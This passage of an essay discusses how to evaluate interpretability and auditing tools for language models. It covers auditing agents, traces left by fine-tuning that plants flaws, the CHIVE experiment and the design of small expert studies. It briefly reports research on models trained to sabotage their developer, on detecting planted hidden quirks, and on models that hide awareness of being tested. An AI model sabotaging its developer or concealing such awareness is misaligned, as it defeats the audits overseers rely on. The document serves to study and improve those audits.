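Kenny and colleagues point out that people's results differed little between the dashboards, which makes any ranking fragile. On a text-classification task, the AI models did so well without help that explanations could barely improve their scores, and the researchers moved this task out of the main analysis. A capable agent might likewise do no better with a tool that would help a less capable human. The researchers expect their method to complement user testing, not replace it, and suggest using it to choose which explanations to test with people.

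Other evidence is more limited. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with participants simulated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They found that the simulation did not match people's behaviour because it showed signs of bias and lacked depth. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to score explanations by simulatability, but treats this as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

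An interpretability tool may help agents more or less than it helps people. An agent can read thousands of feature descriptions without getting tired, so it may benefit from output that would overwhelm a person. But a person can take in a heat map at a glance, while an agent usually receives the same information as a list of numbers. Repeated runs of one agent also vary much less meaningfully than people do, so sixteen runs are closer to one auditor trying sixteen times with no memory of earlier attempts than to sixteen auditors with different training.

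Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested one person working with an auditing agent, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The pair identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. The task was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The result is still useful because the test included harmless models, but it does not show how the person or the agent would have done alone.

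### Traces of the planting

Agents solve the shortage of auditors, but the models they audit still have artificial flaws. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model on material about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this makes the subject easy to read from the model's internals.

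They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples. They translated this average difference into the words closest to it, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One fine-tuned model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The words closest to its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

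An agent based on GPT-5 received this information for 33 fine-tuned models and could ask each one five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. This standard was low because naming the general topic, such as cake baking, was enough for most of the models. On a stricter standard that required details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

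Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can do slightly better on them by always representing that subject. When they removed the difference from the model's activations, the model became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two of the three models they tested also became better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

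A tool can therefore succeed on planted behaviours by detecting how the researchers planted them. If a flaw arose gradually from varied training data, the tool might find nothing. The method also needs the original model for comparison, and an outside auditor may not have it.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In their tests, adding even one unrelated sample for every ten relevant ones made the traces much weaker, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that this remedy is unreliable. ("Model organism" is the usual name for a model with a planted behaviour.)

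They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Without this step, a tool might do better on some models just because their behaviour was more obvious. Then they tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles and three other white-box tools.

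Success depended heavily on the training method, and the method that made one quirk easiest to detect often did not do the same for another. Mixing in unrelated data made the activation oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. With logit lens, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues used, mixing tended to reduce detection. Different tools may therefore partly explain the disagreement between the two papers.

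Two other methods usually made the quirk harder to find. One worked the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. The other, distillation, had a second model learn the quirk from the first model's ordinary answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in the directly trained models and 16% of the time in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this is because the second model never sees the odd, narrowly focused training text, so it doesn't pick up the traces that text leaves.

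These models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were trivial, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models with dangerous flaws. Even with such models, a developer who plants every flaw by the same method may happen to choose a method that suits the tool, and planting more flaws that way will not reveal the problem.

### An experiment on natural behaviour

Without planting, researchers need another source of right answers. *Would this change your answer?* gets them by changing a prompt and measuring what happens. Its procedure, CHIVE, has four steps.

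1. Give the target model thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another AI model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. Have an agent investigate the cause. It edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
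4. Have a judge model check how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weak investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with two parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names were evidently causing it.

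The researchers turned such experiments into test questions. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The right answer was "yes" if the measured rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had moved by 15 or less. They left out edits with effects in between. The "no" questions were hard because each came from an edit that the investigating agent had selected as worth trying.

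The predictor had either the conversation alone or the conversation and up to five uses of one tool. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a sentence or two. The researchers chose these three because they had helped in auditing games. The table shows the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a random "yes" question than to a random "no" question, so guessing would score 0.5.

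| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied how much tool output the predictor could request. They also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but it did not succeed.

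The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Claude changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of questions, depending on the tool and the right answer, and most changes were towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that mattered, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 3 of 479 cases.

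The tool's descriptions could also be plausible but misleading. In one trial, a user asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated function, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. With the tool, the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter, although it had leaned towards the right answer without it.

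### What the missing uplift means

CHIVE differs from the auditing games in its task as well as in testing natural rather than planted behaviour, so the tools' worse results on it may not be due to the behaviour being natural. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover an unknown habit, and it can often do so by looking for concepts that don't fit the conversation, such as cats in a conversation about physics. In CHIVE, the behaviour is already known, and the predictor has to judge which part of the prompt caused it. The activations may contain nothing that looks out of place. A fairer comparison would use the same task for planted and natural behaviours.

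*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to this. The method trains a small part of a model on a suspected behaviour to make any existing tendency easier to see. It distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model and also worked on natural behaviours in open models when the researchers had a suitable model or behaviour for comparison. However, the auditor has to name the behaviour first, so this tests whether a method can confirm a suspicion.

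CHIVE's predictors could read the target's activations but not change them. CHIVE had to forbid steering and similar methods because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor must forecast. The null result therefore does not apply to those methods. It also does not show how high a perfect tool could score, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

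The prediction task is a stand-in, since anyone who can run the target can make the edit and see what happens without a tool. The researchers also selected behaviours with clear causes that a change of prompt could expose, although the result was the same when they included the rest. Anthropic often uses such tools to assess its own models before release, on questions where there is no independent way to check the answer, such as whether a model realised it was being tested but didn't say so. The tools may be better at those questions than at CHIVE's, but their failure on CHIVE's, which can be checked, is still a reason to trust their other answers less.

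Supporters of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. The CHIVE team examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The team described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without revealing the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

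Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so their wording may have hinted at them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field from November, treats how to make internal tools give agents a clear advantage as an open question. For now, a tool's developers can ask a language model or a colleague to guess the cause before anyone opens the tool. If the guess is right, the tool's suggestion added little.

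## Designing a study when only a few experts are available

A team with only eight experts can still test whether its tool helps people reach correct conclusions, as long as demonstrations and interviews don't take up all of the experts' time. One workable plan has four stages.

1. Open sessions. Two or three of the experts try early versions, say what confuses them and suggest what the model might be doing.
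2. A frozen tool and a written prediction. The developers stop changing the tool and write down what they expect the test to show.
3. A scored test. All eight experts judge models that are new to them and to the developers, some with the tool and some without it.
4. Real use. Three to five experts keep the tool for several weeks and use it in their own work.

The scored test takes only four hours per expert, or 32 hours in total, if eight experts each inspect eight models for half an hour per model.

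### Open sessions, and the case against testing too early

The first sessions are for finding interface faults and gathering hypotheses in small, repeated rounds, as Nielsen recommends. Students or colleagues can catch the most obvious faults beforehand, which leaves the experts more time for comments that need their knowledge. When an expert suggests that a model relies on a hospital tag, for example, the host should record the claim and the part of the display that prompted it, so that someone can test the claim later.

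Even informal sessions can be held too early. In *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, Greenberg and Buxton (2008) argue that usability testing can do harm when the design is still a sketch. Think-aloud sessions and similar methods reveal a design's problems but not its potential benefits. Testing a rough new idea will therefore produce a long list of faults, and developers may reject it in favor of a familiar design that has been refined for years. If they keep the idea, they may spend their time fixing it when a different design would have been better.

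Greenberg and Buxton's examples include Sketchpad, a 1963 drawing program that greatly influenced computer graphics. Nobody ran a usability evaluation of it, and they think it would probably have done badly because its controls were complex and its display was poor. Such examples are somewhat one-sided, since they leave out the bad ideas that early testing rightly stopped. The argument also has a limit for interpretability tools, because novelty can excuse a clumsy display, which developers can improve later, but not one that gives users false beliefs about a model.

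In a first session, the team can bring two or three rough designs instead of one, ask the experts what each would be useful for, and leave out the rating scales. Greenberg and Buxton recommend the design critique, a practice from architecture and industrial design in which designers explain their choices and colleagues challenge them. A team that has only a sketch can publish it without a user study. Hornbæk (2013) writes in *Some Whys and Hows of Experiments in Human–Computer Interaction* that many technical contributions are worth publishing without an evaluation, and warns that a poor experiment can distract readers from the main contribution.

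### Freezing the tool and writing a prediction

Once the open sessions stop revealing serious faults, the developers freeze the tool and record its version. They also write down a prediction, because without one they can usually find some result that favours the tool. Greenberg and Buxton complain that researchers tend to set up situations that suit their own technique. They call the result an existence proof because it shows only that the technique can succeed in at least one situation.

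Hornbæk advises researchers to make hypotheses concise and testable, to name what they will measure, and to compare a new design with a strong alternative. For example, a team might predict that experts will correctly judge more models as flawed or clean with the tool than with their usual software. The team should also choose its statistical test in advance and say which results would count against the tool.

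The closest official model is *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for companies testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans. In these studies, doctors read scans with and without the software. The FDA recommends finalizing the analysis and scoring rules before the study starts and using cases that weren't used to develop the software. It also advises against adding cases based on how the software performs on them.

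To test an interpretability tool, someone outside the development team should plant the flaws in the test models, verify them and keep the models. Developers who see the test models may tune the tool to them without intending to. The FDA suggests a "firewall" for any test data that a company wants to use again. Developers learn only the summary results, a log records who looked at the data, and each new study has new readers. If the developers find out which models their users misjudged, they will need new models to test the next version.

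### Eight experts and eight models

Suppose the outsider prepares four flawed models and four clean ones, then splits them into two sets, each with two flawed and two clean. Every expert judges one set with the tool and the other without it.

| Experts | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Set A with the tool | Set B without it |
| 3 and 4 | Set A without the tool | Set B with it |
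| 5 and 6 | Set B with the tool | Set A without it |
| 7 and 8 | Set B without the tool | Set A with it |

Four experts judge each set with the tool and four judge it without, so neither condition benefits if one set is easier. Half of the experts use the tool first. The order of models within a session can follow a Latin square, in which each model comes first for one expert, second for another, and so on.

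For each model, experts write down whether it is flawed, what the flaw is and how confident they are. The main score is the number of correct verdicts out of four in each condition. The team should report separately how often experts named the right flaw.

The simplest analysis is a sign test, which counts how many experts did better with the tool. Leaving ties aside, if the tool made no difference, each expert would be equally likely to do better or worse, and the chance of all eight doing better would be 1 in 256. Doubling this to allow for all eight doing worse gives p = 0.008. If seven do better and one does worse, p = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

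In an invented example, seven experts each judge one more model correctly with the tool than without it, and the eighth judges one fewer. Altogether, the experts are right in 24 of 32 verdicts with the tool (75%) and 18 of 32 without it (56%). The sign test gives p = 0.07. A t-test, which uses the size of each expert's gain or loss, gives p = 0.02, but eight scores are too few to check its assumptions. A team that chose its test after seeing the results could report whichever result it preferred.

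The design can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose the tool raises every expert's chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 75%. With four models in each condition, many experts will by chance score the same or worse with the tool, and the sign test will give p < 0.05 in the tool's favour only about 23% of the time. With eight models in each condition, this rises to about 43%. If each expert can spare another four hours, adding models is a good use of the time.

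### Why false alarms must count

Counting only the flaws people find rewards a tool that merely makes them more suspicious, whereas counting correct verdicts also takes false alarms into account. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the same problem in research on hypnosis. Hypnosis sometimes helps people recall more, but it also leads them to report more things that never happened, so it is unclear whether their memory has improved or they have become more willing to say yes.

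Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each model arouses some amount of suspicion in the expert, who calls the model flawed if the suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed models should arouse more suspicion on average, though the two ranges overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of flawed models that experts call flawed, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models they call flawed. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.75) is 0.67. A d′ of 0 means experts can't tell flawed models from clean ones.

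If experts using one tool have a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, their d′ is 1.35. If experts using a second tool have the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.60, their d′ is only 0.42. Counting only hits would make the tools look equally good, although users of the second call most clean models flawed. In the invented results above, if hits rose from 6 of 16 without the tool to 12 of 16 with it while false alarms stayed at 4 of 16, d′ rose from 0.36 to 1.35. The experts therefore became better at telling the models apart, not just more suspicious.

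This formula isn't suitable for individual experts, because each sees only two flawed models in each condition. The hit rate can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of models of each kind. But with two models of each kind, even a perfect score gives a corrected d′ of only 1.93, so the correction largely determines the result. It is better to pool the verdicts of all eight experts, as above, and report d′ as a descriptive statistic. However, pooling makes statistical testing harder and is suitable only when the experts have similar ability and similar thresholds.

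d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for flawed and clean models. Yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether the spreads are equal, but confidence ratings can, given enough of them.

False alarms also matter more in practice than in a test where half of the models are flawed. With a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, 75% of the models that experts flag in the test are flawed. If only one model in 20 is flawed, that share falls to about 14%. The FDA adds that readers may change their behaviour if they realise that a study has unusually many abnormal cases. Experts should therefore know that some models may be clean, but not how many.

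### New experts and new models

If all eight experts do better with the tool, an exact 95% interval for the share of similar experts who would do better runs from 63% to 100%. If seven do, it runs from 47% to nearly 100%. Both intervals apply only to new experts who are similar to the original eight and who judge the same eight models. The FDA warns that results from a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues at one clinic, may not apply to everyone who will use the software.

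The sign test across experts gives no information about other models. *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016) illustrates the problem with invented data in which three people rate ice cream and cake in the same three flavours. Each person's average ratings are the same in two versions of the data, and an analysis of those averages gives p = 0.02 in favour of ice cream. But in the second version, the ratings depend heavily on which flavour each person is tasting. Treating both people and flavours as samples gives p < 0.001 for the first version and p = 0.096 for the second. Chang and Lane stress that using the same items in both conditions does not solve this problem.

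The test with eight models could go wrong in the same way. The tool's whole gain of six correct verdicts could come from two flawed models, with correct verdicts rising from zero to four out of four on one and from one to three out of four on the other. A sign test across models would then have two improvements and six ties, giving p = 0.5. The team should therefore publish the results for each model and, if it has enough data, use a statistical model with random effects for both experts and models.

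With only four flawed models, a sign test across models would give p = 0.125 even if experts did better with the tool on all four. One improvement is to prepare sixteen models and give each expert a different selection of eight. This doubles the sample of models without taking more of the experts' time, though fewer people judge each model. The sixteen should have different flaws, planted in different ways, but the result may still not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

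### Faults to prevent during the test

Balancing the order of the sessions cancels the effect of practice on average, but not learning that carries over mainly in one direction. An expert who discovers a hospital tag with the tool may look for tags in the next session without it, which would make the tool seem less useful than it is. The two sets should therefore contain different flaws, and experts should get no feedback until both sessions are over. The team can also compare the first sessions alone, when four experts had the tool and four had not yet used it in the test. This avoids carry-over but is much less precise.

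The open sessions cause a similar problem, because some of the eight experts already know the tool. The team should check whether the results hold for the newcomers. Everyone also needs enough training on models that aren't used in the test. Carpendale (2008) notes in *Evaluating Information Visualizations* that people often know existing software much better than a new prototype, which can skew a comparison against the prototype.

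Differences in difficulty between models can still spoil a balanced design. If everyone judges a model correctly without the tool, or if its flaw is impossible to find, the team can't use that model to learn whether the tool helps. The team can identify such models in a pilot with people who won't take part in the main test. It should run the pilot without the tool, so that it can't keep the models on which the tool happens to work.

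When making enough models is the main difficulty, experts can judge each model without the tool, commit to a verdict, and then judge it again with the tool. Differences between models then don't affect the comparison, but experts get extra time for the second verdict, and they may put less effort into the first because they know they will get the tool. To discourage low effort on the first verdict, the FDA suggests skipping the second judgment for some randomly chosen cases, and telling experts which ones only after they commit to it.

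A grader who wants the tool to succeed may also be generous to answers that relied on it. Graders therefore shouldn't know which experts had the tool, but an answer that mentions "feature 4,108" reveals this. The answer form should have one box for the verdict and the flaw, and a separate box for the evidence, so that two graders can mark the first box without seeing the second. The graders should decide before the test whether "it uses something in the corner of the image" counts as naming a hospital tag.

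### Weeks of real use

In a scored test, researchers choose the question and set a time limit, so the test cannot show whether experts would choose the tool for their own work or what they would use it for. *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (Shneiderman and Plaisant, 2006) proposes finding this out through long-term case studies. Researchers follow three to five experts, preferably with different goals, for several weeks to several months while the experts work on their own problems.

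In Shneiderman and Plaisant's method, the researchers first remove obvious usability problems, train the experts and document their current method. They agree with each expert what would count as success, such as submitting a scientific paper. The software then records which features the expert uses, and the expert keeps a log book of problems and insights. Visits are long and frequent at first, then shorter and rarer. The researchers also tell experts to use whichever tool is best for each task, so that they don't choose the new one to please the researchers.

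In one such study, researchers followed five users of a data analysis tool for an hour a week, for up to six weeks. Two dropped out. The other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made what the researchers considered important discoveries, such as a strong link between a gene and body composition. The researchers would probably have missed these in a one-hour session. As Carpendale notes, an insight may come days or weeks after someone has used a display.

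Such success is hard to attribute to the tool. Shneiderman and Plaisant acknowledge that new results from colleagues or a change of management can also help a project succeed. The researchers help too, by answering questions, converting files and modifying the software on request. Sometimes a researcher even operates the interface for the expert. *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a guide from Shneiderman and Plaisant's laboratory at the University of Maryland (HCIL), calls this "chauffeur mode". According to the guide, researchers should report it, along with the cases where the tool didn't help and the obstacles they met.

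For an interpretability tool, success might mean that the expert finds a flaw and confirms it by another method, such as changing the input or retraining the model. The log should also record suspicions that turned out to be wrong. If the developers change the tool during this stage, they should report that the scored test was done on an earlier version.

### Reporting the results

A team that has run only open sessions could write: "Three experts each used the tool for an hour. They reported eleven interface problems, nine of which we fixed, and suggested two hypotheses about the model, which we have not tested. We did not measure whether the tool helps people reach correct conclusions."

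The invented results above show a gain that was scored but is imprecise, and they would support this summary: "Eight experts judged eight models, four of which had planted flaws. Their verdicts were right 75% of the time with the tool and 56% without it, and they raised four false alarms in each condition. Seven of the eight experts did better with the tool (sign test, p = 0.07). All of the gain came from two models, so the tool may not help with others."

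A team that finds no gain in accuracy could write: "Most experts said that the tool helped them, but they judged 19 of 32 models correctly with it and 19 of 32 without it. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit." The abstract should include this result as well as the favourable comments.

A reviewer can check most of this with a few questions:

- What did the participants do that could have shown the tool to be wrong or useless?
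- Who knew the right answers, and how did they establish them without the tool?
- What did people use in the comparison condition, and how well did they know it?
- How many models were clean, and how often did people call them flawed?
- Had the developers seen the test models before they froze the tool?
- Did the graders know who had used the tool?
- Does the gain hold for most experts and most models, or does it depend on one or two?
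- Does the abstract claim more than the study measured?
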